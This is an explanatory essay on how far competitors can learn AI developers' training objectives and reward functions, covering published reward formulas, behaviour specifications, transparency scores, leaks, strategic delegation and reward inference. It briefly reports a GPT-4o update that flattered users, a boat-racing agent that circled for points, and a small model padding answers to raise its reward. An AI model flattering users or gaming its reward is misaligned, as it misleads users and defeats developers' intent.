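# Whether rivals can observe AI developers' training objectives and reward specifications

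## What is a training objective, and who would want to see it?

A training objective is the quantity that a training process pushes an AI model to increase or decrease. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose this quantity rather than programming the model's behaviour line by line. It might be the share of mathematics problems the model answers correctly. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve that quantity. The choice of objective largely determines what kind of system results, but outsiders usually see only part of it. Competitors, customers and regulators all have reasons to want to see more. Economic theory suggests that a developer may also benefit when rivals know what goal it has given its system.

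### The kinds of objective

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and at each point assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The pretraining loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

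This loss does not favour a useful answer over a plausible continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had been through little beyond pretraining. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, answered in two sentences.

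Most of those later stages use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. For qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity, developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and then train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of response that people preferred. The reward model then stands in for the human judges. The standard version of the objective has two terms:

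maximise (average reward) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from what it was before this stage, and β sets the weight of that penalty. So even in the simplest case, an outsider who obtained the reward model but not β would have only part of the objective.

Where an answer is definitely right or wrong, developers don't need the reward model. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) defines the reward as 1 if the response matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. This method works best for mathematics and programming. A newer approach extends it to open-ended tasks by using rubrics, which divide the quality of a response into explicit criteria. Another language model judges each criterion, and the training program combines the results into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even when an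 answer can be checked, developers must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or length.

The French company Mistral published one such set of choices in *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on its first reasoning model. A response that breaks the required format scores 0 and receives no further grading. A response in the right format earns 0.1, and a correct final answer adds 0.9. Another 0.1 follows if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language. Mistral added this term because early versions mixed English, Chinese and Russian. As a response nears the maximum length, a penalty rises linearly from 0 to 0.1. A correct answer in the right format and the user's language therefore scores 1.1, or 1.05 if it ends halfway through the penalty zone. A wrong answer in the right format and language scores 0.2.

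*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses quite different weights: 0.25 for format, 0.25 for including some reasoning and 0.5 for a correct answer. A wrong answer that is properly formatted and includes some reasoning therefore earns half the maximum reward. Someone who knew only that both teams reward correct answers in a proper format would have missed this.

### Specification, reward and behaviour

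People often confuse three things when they discuss what an AI system is "trained to do": what the developer says it wants, what training scores, and what the model ends up doing.

The first of these appears in a behaviour specification, a document in which a developer states how its model should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", and explains that the company deliberately leaves out details such as exact training recipes. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes a counterpart, *Claude's Constitution*, which is used directly in training and is written mainly for the model itself. Both documents describe the intended behaviour but reveal very little about how it is scored, and neither contains anything like Mistral's 0.1 and 0.9.

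A developer's published specification and its training rewards can conflict. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and it withdrew the update within days. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged such flattery. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. A competitor who knew the new mix of rewards might have predicted the flattery, but relying on the specification would have led to the wrong prediction.

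A developer does not always know what its own reward favours. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward gave higher scores to responses that mentioned the creatures than to responses to the same problem that did not. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to responses where the setting was off. An outsider could not have learned from an accurate one-line description of this reward ("encourages a playful, nerdy style") that it favoured mentions of goblins, and the people who wrote the reward did not find out for some months.

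Having the exact formula helps more, though not reliably. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model had to give minimal answers, with no surplus features, and an error-free program checked the results. Within 25 training steps, the reward rose by 0.012 while the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%. The formula gave more weight to completeness than to brevity, so it rewarded padding. A careful reader of the formula could perhaps have predicted this. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result that would probably have been harder to predict. Researchers trained models to produce formal descriptions of processes and scored them on three qualities. The syntactic score was lower when syntactic quality had 60% of the total weight (0.662) than when all three qualities had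 equal weight (0.926).

A developer can measure, at least roughly, how far a model's behaviour departs from its specification. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, with another model as grader. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The prompts were mostly simple everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously because the score does not weight prompts by importance or by how often such cases arise. According to OpenAI, the remaining gap may arise because training lags behind a revision of the document, accidentally teaches the wrong thing or cannot cover every situation, or because a model gives the right outputs in training for reasons that produce the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

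That last explanation also makes it difficult to infer the objective from behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI consider a model that starts writing list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) after coming to believe that its grader prefers them. The model may be seeking the reward, it may have inferred that the user would like list comprehensions too, or the training may have made list comprehensions more salient. The code looks the same in each case. To tell the explanations apart, the researchers make the grader's supposed preference conflict with another authority's and see which one the model follows.

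### Who would want to look

The most familiar use of such knowledge is copying, most obviously by competing developers. Lambert notes that when the Chinese company DeepSeek documented the training of its R1 reasoning model, Alibaba and Xiaomi followed much the same recipe for some of their own models. To copy a recipe, a developer needs details of the checks, the weights, the data and the order of the stages.

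A competitor may also want to know a goal in order to respond to it without copying it, and so may the AI agents that other parties send to negotiate or trade. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) surveys research that already includes language models that take part in auctions and act for people in matching markets. Suppose two such agents bid for the same goods. Each would benefit a good deal from knowing whether the other's objective counts auctions won or profit on what it buys, because an agent that is rewarded for winning will keep bidding past the point where one that is rewarded for profit drops out. This information can fit in a sentence, and it helps predict what the rival agent will do but not how to build it.

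Customers worry instead about whose interests the model serves. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising responses to benefit users, not to increase revenue or time on the site that does users no good. No single answer from ChatGPT could show whether the company keeps that promise, because a response that serves the user often looks like one that prolongs the conversation. A regulator with access to the reward function could compare it with the promise and look for goals that harm third parties, though what the law entitles regulators to see is a separate question. The wider public can mostly just debate the stated aims, and OpenAI publishes them partly for that purpose.

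### The developer as principal

Economists have long studied how a principal, such as the owner of a firm, sets a goal for an agent, such as a manager, to act on. The contract between them determines what the agent has reason to pursue, for instance through a bonus tied to profit or sales. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this comparison to AI, with the designer as principal, the AI system as agent and the reward function as the contract. Real contracts never specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, as an ideal contract would, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money and courts cannot verify some facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions fall short for parallel reasons. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the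 system collected them by circling the targets without ever finishing the race.

Later work has applied the comparison to language models. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that a complete contract would need an optimal reward for every possible input-output pair, which no developer can supply. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a badly defined objective function as a standard case of the principal-agent problem.

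The comparison with managers' contracts is imperfect. A human manager has their own interests and wants payment for setting them aside, whereas an AI system does not negotiate over its reward function, so the developer's position is simpler than the owner's. It is harder in another respect, because a bonus clause states directly what the manager will earn, while a training objective only shapes a model, sometimes loosely, as the goblins show. The word "principal" also has different meanings. In the comparison with contracts, it means whoever sets the training objective, while Anthropic's constitution uses "principals" for the company, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users.

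Most of this literature is about principals who accidentally reward something other than what they want. In the theory of strategic delegation, the principal does this deliberately, giving the agent a goal that differs from its own in order to change how rivals behave.

### Equilibrium and commitment

Suppose developer A already sells an AI coding service, and developer B is deciding whether to enter the market. If B enters, A can either cut its price or leave it unchanged. The table shows hypothetical profits in millions of dollars.

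| | A's plan: cut the price if B enters | A's plan: keep the price if B enters |
|---|---|---|
| **B enters** | A 0, B −1 | A 2, B 2 |
| **B stays out** | A 5, B 0 | A 5, B 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. This game has two. In the first, B enters and A keeps its price. In the second, B stays out because A plans to cut its price if B enters, and A has no reason to change that plan because it never has to carry it out. A's threat is empty, because if B did enter, A would earn 2 by keeping its price and nothing by cutting it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that does not depend on empty threats. Only the first equilibrium is subgame-perfect, so B enters and each developer earns 2.

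A would do better if it could commit to its threat. A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later behaviour, and delegation is one way to make one. Suppose A hands its pricing to an AI agent whose training objective rewards market share and ignores profit, and A cannot retrain or overrule the agent in time. The agent will cut the price if B enters, whatever the cost to A. If B knows this, it stays out, and A earns 5 without the agent ever cutting the price.

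With the objective hidden and everything else the same, B enters if it expects an ordinary profit-seeking competitor. The agent then starts a price war, and A earns 0, less than the 2 it would have earned with an undistorted agent.

AI developers have good commercial reasons to keep their reward functions secret, because a rival who sees the details can copy them. Yet a goal that nobody else can see may fail to influence anyone. A might try to disclose the goal but not the reward function, since "our agent maximises market share" reveals very little engineering. But that sentence is only a specification. B knows that A would like it to be believed whether or not it is true, so B has reason to want evidence from the reward function or from the agent's conduct. Secrecy does not always defeat the threat, because B has to form some expectation about the agent even when it sees nothing, and B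 could guess correctly that A has trained the agent to fight.

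## What do AI developers reveal about their objectives, on purpose or by accident?

In the pricing example, developer A could announce that its agent maximises market share, but developer B could not check. Real developers make many such announcements in behaviour specifications, system cards (documents that accompany a new model and mostly report its safety tests) and sometimes technical reports on how they trained a model. Nearly all of this material states aims. Some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also publish a reward formula, though even they tend to withhold the data and reward models that determine what the formula rewards. Some of the most specific facts about the largest closed developers became public only because something went wrong.

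### Behaviour specifications

The specifications are the easiest documents to find. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and competitors can compare one version with the next. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced new wording on how models should handle false premises and relate to teenagers. Competitors can also infer some of OpenAI's plans from the revisions, because the company tries to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models.

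OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, businesses and users by authority, separates rules that nobody can override from defaults that users can change, and illustrates hard cases with good and bad responses. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. In the good response, the assistant writes the plan, while in the bad one it begins by questioning the ethics of the business. Reward models learn from pairs of this kind, so the examples are closer to training material than anything else in the Model Spec. However, there are few of them, and OpenAI does not try to include every distinction in its internal policies. The document contains no reward formula, weights or instructions to graders, and OpenAI explains that such details may change even when the behaviour it wants does not.

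The Model Spec opens with OpenAI's own goals. OpenAI explains that its mission is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that mission autonomously. They should follow the ranked instructions instead. This bears directly on delegation, because a leading developer is openly stating that it gives its agent a goal different from its own. OpenAI's reason, which has nothing to do with rivals, is that it does not want to settle moral questions for everyone by training models to decide which instructions deserve obedience. A competitor who reads the passage learns that the goals differ, but not how strongly the training enforces the difference.

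Anthropic's constitution is closer to the training itself, though Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the text to generate synthetic data, including example conversations and rankings of responses. Since reward models learn from rankings, a rival could have its own model rank responses against the published text and get a signal that resembles part of Anthropic's. It would not need permission, because the constitution's licence lets anyone use it for any purpose. The rival would still have to guess the prompts that turn the text into rankings, and how much those rankings count relative to whatever rewards Anthropic uses for coding and mathematics.

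The constitution covers only Anthropic's main production models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, describes two other models that Anthropic did not expect to release widely, one of them somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. Readers of the constitution cannot safely assume that it describes the goals of such models.

### System cards and admissions of error

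System cards contain less about general aims and a little more about particular behaviours. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models collects such statements from each company for a transparency index. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card on how Anthropic made the model "helpful, honest, and harmless" using human feedback, Constitutional AI (a method in which a model judges responses against written principles) and the training of selected character traits. A rival can learn from this which techniques Anthropic used, but not which traits it selected or how much weight they carried.

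OpenAI's system card for o3, a reasoning model from 2025, reveals more fragments of the company's training objectives. The passages in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* show that OpenAI trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on their chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI also taught o3 to respect a hierarchy of instructions, to refuse to identify people from photographs, and to refuse dangerous biological requests without refusing harmless ones. A competitor could collect such remarks over several releases and compile a decent list of what OpenAI rewards or penalises. The list would not show how much each item counts, and it would mostly cover safety, which system cards are meant to report on. OpenAI says much less about what it rewards to make a model commercially attractive.

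Developers tend to disclose facts about the reward itself after a mistake. OpenAI mentioned the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training when it had to explain the model's flattery, and described the scores behind the "Nerdy" personality when it had to explain the goblins. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report seems to be a similar case. The problems that Mowshowitz lists from it include training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and exposing the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot". If a grader can see the chain of thought, training may shape it as well as the answer. The effective objective then covers something that the developer did not mean to reward and would not have included in a statement of aims.

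Rivals can learn only a limited amount from admissions like these. Developers make them only about errors they have noticed and decided to discuss, so they usually describe parts of the objective that the developer has since removed or plans to remove.

Some outsiders see more than the public does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received both redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic risk report to review, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A rival learns from this arrangement only what the reviewer is allowed to pass on and chooses to. The report concerned the risk of sabotage by the models, so the arrangement is a precedent for showing a chosen reader a sensitive document, but not yet a reward function.

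### A published reward, and what it leaves out

Developers of open-weight models have less to hide, since anyone can already run and modify the product. The best-known published reward belongs to DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For problems in mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek avoided reward models, which it thought the system would learn to exploit. It used rules instead. One term rewarded a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, rewarded putting the reasoning between the required tags. A later term rewarded reasoning in the right language, because the first version of the model mixed several. In the last round of reinforcement learning DeepSeek added general requests, such as writing tasks, for which no rule can decide whether a response is good. The scheme then looked roughly like this:

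reasoning problem: reward = correct answer + format + language

general request: reward = reward model's score + format + language

An outsider with the answer key can compute the first line for any response. The second includes a large neural network that DeepSeek did not release. In a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek explains that it judged harmlessness over the whole response, including the reasoning. From this, outsiders can learn which text the score covers, but not what the reward model counts as harmful.

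The order of the stages is public too. DeepSeek started from its V3 base model, fine-tuned it on thousands of "cold-start" examples of long reasoning, and applied reinforcement learning with the rules. It then used the resulting model to produce new examples and retrained the base model on the good ones, along with material on writing and factual questions. The last stage was the mixed round of reinforcement learning. Stanford CRFM gave R1 full points for the description of its training stages and their objectives.

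A rival who wanted to reproduce R1 would still lack a good deal:

- the problems and answer keys that DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning;
- the cold-start examples, and the roughly 800,000 further examples, averaging 5,000 tokens each, on which it fine-tuned the model;
- the reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, with the judgements behind them;
- the training code, since DeepSeek released only the code for running the model;
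- the mix of languages and subjects in the pretraining data, and the filters that DeepSeek applied to it.

Computing power would be a minor obstacle by comparison. According to figures Stanford CRFM collected, the first experimental version of R1 took 512 graphics processors about 198 hours, and R1 itself took about 80 more. DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, on top of an estimated $5.6 million for the base model, which rivals could download. Without the missing items, nobody could compute the same reward, but Alibaba and Xiaomi still managed to follow much of the recipe.

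Later reports have followed R1's example, though more of the reward now depends on criteria that cannot be written as a formula. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said it had kept rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and added a length penalty. For general tasks, it used a model as grader, with a separate rubric for each prompt. Those rubrics determine what is rewarded, and there are too many to summarise in a paper. In early 2026 Moonshot, another Chinese developer, reported that it had trained Kimi K2.5 to divide work among several copies of itself, using separate reward terms for succeeding at the task, starting subtasks in parallel and finishing them. It reduced the weights of the last two to zero during training, so a rival who saw only the final reward would not see the terms that had taught the model to delegate.

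In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google describes the training of Gemini 2.5, a closed model, only in general terms. It lists three stages: pretraining on filtered data, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It says the last two align the model with Google's "policies and desiderata" and also enable other capabilities. This would be true of almost any commercial chatbot, so a competitor could not use it to distinguish Gemini's reward from that of any other model trained in the usual way.

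The table compares what the different documents contain.

| Document | Aims | Reward formula | Weights | Reward model or grading prompts | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Detailed | No | No | No | A few example responses |
| Claude's constitution | Detailed | No | No | No | No |
| System cards for o3 and Claude 4 | Scattered | No | No | No | Broad categories only |
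| DeepSeek's reports on R1 | Brief | Yes | For the rules | Reward models withheld | Amounts and stages, not the data |

A rival who wants to copy a model would much prefer the information in the last row. It is less clear which row would be most useful to a rival who wants to predict how the model will treat a customer or a competitor. DeepSeek's formula explains why R1 works hard on mathematics problems, but gives almost no indication of how it would behave in a negotiation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents discuss such situations at length, but readers have to trust that the training rewards the behavior described.

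### How the developers compare

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of disclosure across the industry. It scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its leading model: 34 on the resources and methods that went into it, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. The researchers approached 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material, with help from an AI agent, and let the companies respond. Two people independently scored every answer and agreed 89.4% of the time.

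The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new and only 9 were unchanged. The set of companies also changed. But seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, and some had withdrawn information they used to give. Meta went from 60 to 31, OpenAI from 49 to 35 and Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the history of the Index, which shows that a company can stay in the business without this much secrecy. The project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists no later edition.

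Four of the questions bear on training objectives.

| Question | What earns the point | Companies that earned it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Model objectives | The purpose, formula or measured effect of each training stage | About half |
| Capabilities taxonomy | A list of abilities that the developer optimised for after pretraining | 7 |
| Mitigations taxonomy | A list of safety measures applied after pretraining | 8 |
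| Code access | Code that lets others train and run the model | 1 (IBM) |

Wan and colleagues report that companies disclose less about training stages and objectives than in earlier editions. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that did not earn the points for disclosing them. Scores are much higher for behaviour policy, which covers matters such as what a model may and may not do. They average 67%, with 100% for Anthropic and 75% for OpenAI. Companies are thus considerably more willing to describe the behaviour they want than the training meant to produce it.

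A company can earn the Index's point for "model objectives" by describing its intent, without giving a formula. Stanford's sample answer for full marks is five short sentences that anyone who had read a textbook could have written. One of them explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback aligns the model's outputs with human preferences. Google earned the point for the description of Gemini quoted above, and DeepSeek earned the same point for documents that include an actual reward rule. Because the Index measures whether a company has described its training stages, it can't show how many of the 13 have disclosed anything that would let an outsider calculate a reward. The number seems to be small, judging by the reports on individual companies.

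Disclosure also varies between models from the same company. Mistral was scored on its Medium 3 model and received no points for resources and methods, a category that includes the training objective. In the same year, it published the exact reward for another model, Magistral, including the 0.1 for using the right language. A report on the particular model is therefore a better guide to what a developer rewards than the firm's reputation for openness.

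Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, and the gap was widest on resources and methods. Anthropic did not submit a report, but its zero on objectives reflects its own answer rather than a document the researchers missed. In the reply that Stanford CRFM prints, the company writes that each stage has "numerous objectives that we do not exhaustively list out". The scorers accepted that general-purpose training involves many explicit and implicit objectives, but withheld the point.

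Anthropic gave a different reply elsewhere, using a standard sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 questions. Google was more specific, telling Wan and colleagues that competitors might be able to work out its approach from figures for computing power and model size combined with other details. It also mentioned security risks. Both companies are worried about copying. Neither argued that a rival would gain by knowing its model's objective, which is what matters in the theory of delegation. The companies may not have thought about their objectives in this way, or they may see no reason to mention it in a questionnaire. Either way, their secrecy about rewards is not evidence that they are hiding a distorted objective.

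### Leaks, lawsuits and departing staff

Information about objectives also leaks, and contractors are probably the biggest source. Developers pay outside firms to write example answers and grade responses, and the graders need instructions. Those instructions are the closest thing to a written reward function for the part of training that relies on human judgement.

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a large supplier of this kind of labour, kept thousands of pages of project material for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were Google manuals marked "confidential" that described problems with its Bard chatbot and how contractors should correct them. A competitor who read them would have learned more about what Google was trying to improve at the time than Google's public documents revealed.

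Two months later Reuters obtained an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Its more than 200 pages set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. The standards permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Wan and colleagues found that Meta had published categories of restricted behaviour for its Llama 2 model but nothing comparable for Llama 4. The leak therefore filled a gap in Meta's disclosures with grading standards, which are closer to the training objective than any public statement of Meta's values.

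Anthropic's constitution was partly public before Anthropic published it. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the company's staff knew an earlier version as the "soul" doc. In November 2025, a user prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages of it, and Anthropic confirmed that the text came from a real document it had used in training.

People who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Many AI companies are in California, where the law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids taking files, and in August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before going to work for OpenAI. But a researcher who remembers that a certain reward made a model flatter its users can pass that on in a single conversation, without leaving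 the evidence that copying files would. Staff movement could well be the most important way rivals learn about training objectives, but it is hard to assess because the public record consists mainly of disputes over documents.

The clearest criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand files while secretly working with companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. They would help a rival train a large model but reveal little about what Google trains its models to do.

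Lawsuits have so far exposed training data more than rewards. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, a judge described in June 2025 how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and bought printed books in bulk to scan them. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Copyright claims naturally lead to questions about data. A case about a chatbot's harmful advice, or about a broken promise to put users first, would give plaintiffs more reason to request reward functions and grading guidelines. But a court can restrict sensitive documents to the lawyers and experts in the case, so a competitor might see nothing. Wan and colleagues also suggest that the copyright cases discourage developers from disclosing what data they use.

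In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had also entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

These messages would probably have been of little use to someone who wanted to copy a model, since they are a poor substitute for code and data. But employees who design rewards also write to each other about what those rewards should favour, and a rival who only wanted to know an agent's goal might need just one such message.

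## Can a rival work out the objective from the model itself?

A competitor that never gets hold of such a message can still study the model, since anyone can send most commercial models as many prompts as they are willing to pay for. But many different rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, so a competitor cannot tell from behaviour alone which one the developer used. This is a serious obstacle to copying the reward, but a smaller one to predicting what the model will do next, at least until circumstances change.

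### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to find behaviour that earns a lot of it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out the problem of finding what an agent is maximising, given that it acts optimally. One early use was teaching machines to drive. It is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade off speed against safety and comfort, so Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), had their algorithm learn the task from an expert's demonstrations.

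A reward that is always zero fits any behaviour, because every course of action earns the same and is therefore optimal. An observer who wants a more informative answer has to add an assumption. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell chose to favour simple rewards, which are non-zero in only a few situations. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but developers do not have to follow it. Mistral's published reward, for example, had separate terms for format, correctness, language and length.

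Rescaling causes a similar problem. If one pricing strategy earns a reward of 10 and another earns 8, doubling the rewards gives 20 and 16, and the agent still prefers the first.

A less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The developer assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation and adds the change in potential to the reward at every step. For an agent that negotiates sales, the potential might be 0 at the start, 3 after the agent makes an offer, 5 after the parties agree a price, and 0 when the talks end. The agent then gains 3 for making the offer and 2 for agreeing the price, and loses 5 on signing, for a total of zero. If the talks collapse after the offer, it loses the 3 it gained. The added rewards total zero on every route, so they don't change the best strategy.

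In the general version, a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential, s the situation before the step and s′ the situation after it. Over a whole episode these terms sum to −Φ(start), which the agent cannot affect. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, apart from rescaling, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. Developers use such bonuses to speed up learning, so a competitor would want to know about them to repeat the training, but could ignore them when predicting how the agent acts once it has fully learned its task.

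*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of a reward function each kind of evidence leaves undetermined, even with unlimited data. It shows that an agent that always picks the best option reveals less about its reward function than one that sometimes picks a worse option. If an agent always takes the better of two deals, its choices cannot show whether the gap between them was 1 or 100. If it chooses the worse deal less often as the gap widens, an observer who knows how error-prone the agent is in general can work out the size of the gap. Language models choose their words at random according to probabilities, so they are the more revealing kind of agent.

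### When the reward can be calculated

For a language model, a formula can recover most of the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used it to train models on human preferences without a separate reward model, but the formula also shows what an outsider would need to know.

The standard objective from the first section was the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, here called the reference model. For a prompt x, write p(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives response y, and p_ref(y|x) for the probability that the reference model does. Training then maximises the average, over the trained model's responses, of

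r(x,y) − β log[p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)]

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing. The gain from putting slightly more probability on y is r(x,y) − β log[p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)] − β. This must therefore be the same number for every response to the prompt, since otherwise training could still improve the total by moving probability towards the response with the higher value. Rearranging gives

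r(x,y) = β log[p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. In words, the responses that training made more likely are the ones the reward favoured, and the size of the change shows by how much.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the probability of answer A from 0.2 to 0.6 while that of answer B falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The unknown c(x) cancels when we subtract one reward from the other:

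r(A) − r(B) = 0.1 × [log(0.6/0.2) − log(0.1/0.4)] = 0.1 × (1.10 + 1.39) ≈ 0.25

On the scale of Mistral's reward, this would be two and a half times the bonus for using the right language. The formula cannot compare answers to different prompts, because c(x) may differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that rewards that differ only in c(x) lead to the same trained model, so not knowing c(x) does not make a prediction less accurate.

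An outsider with paid access lacks most of the inputs to this calculation. If the service returns only text, the outsider has to estimate p(y|x) by asking the same question repeatedly. For a one-word answer with a probability of 0.6, a thousand attempts give an estimate within about three percentage points. This method fails for a page-long response, because the same response will practically never come up twice.

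The reference model is harder still to obtain, because developers of closed models sell the finished model and keep earlier versions private. Open weights help only partly. DeepSeek's base model is public, but R1 was fine-tuned before its last round of reinforcement learning, so a rival comparing R1 with the base model would wrongly attribute the effects of that fine-tuning to the reward.

The outsider doesn't know β either. With β at 0.5, the same four probabilities would imply a reward gap of 1.24. The formula also holds only if training reached the optimum. If training had stopped when A was at 0.4 and B at 0.2, the calculation would give a gap of 0.14 instead of the true 0.25. A real model also goes through several training stages, each with its own reward and reference model.

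### Recovering rewards in the laboratory

Researchers have recovered usable rewards when they could supply the missing pieces themselves. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two very small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to reconstruct that reward from pairs of responses, a non-toxic one from the trained model and a toxic one from the untrained model. The reconstructed reward had to score the non-toxic response higher.

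On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the reconstructed rewards classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. A stricter check is to train a fresh model on the reconstructed reward and compare it with the original. For the smaller model, the estimated probability of toxic output fell from 12.38% to 6.71% after training on the true reward and to 6.15% after training on the reconstructed one. For the larger model, it fell much less, from 23.65% to 22.16% with the true reward and 22.29% with the reconstructed one.

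The same experiment illustrates the ambiguity. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight that they compared were about equally good at spotting toxicity but scored the sentences quite differently. Some gave large penalties for toxic text, while others gave large bonuses for harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength, since a practitioner can choose the version that suits the task. But it would also make it harder for a competitor to tell which version the developer had used.

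The researchers also knew in advance that the hidden reward concerned toxicity, and chose their examples to match. A competitor studying a commercial assistant would have to guess which qualities to compare, out of everything a developer might reward. Even OpenAI didn't think to check its own model for frequent mentions of goblins until the habit was obvious.

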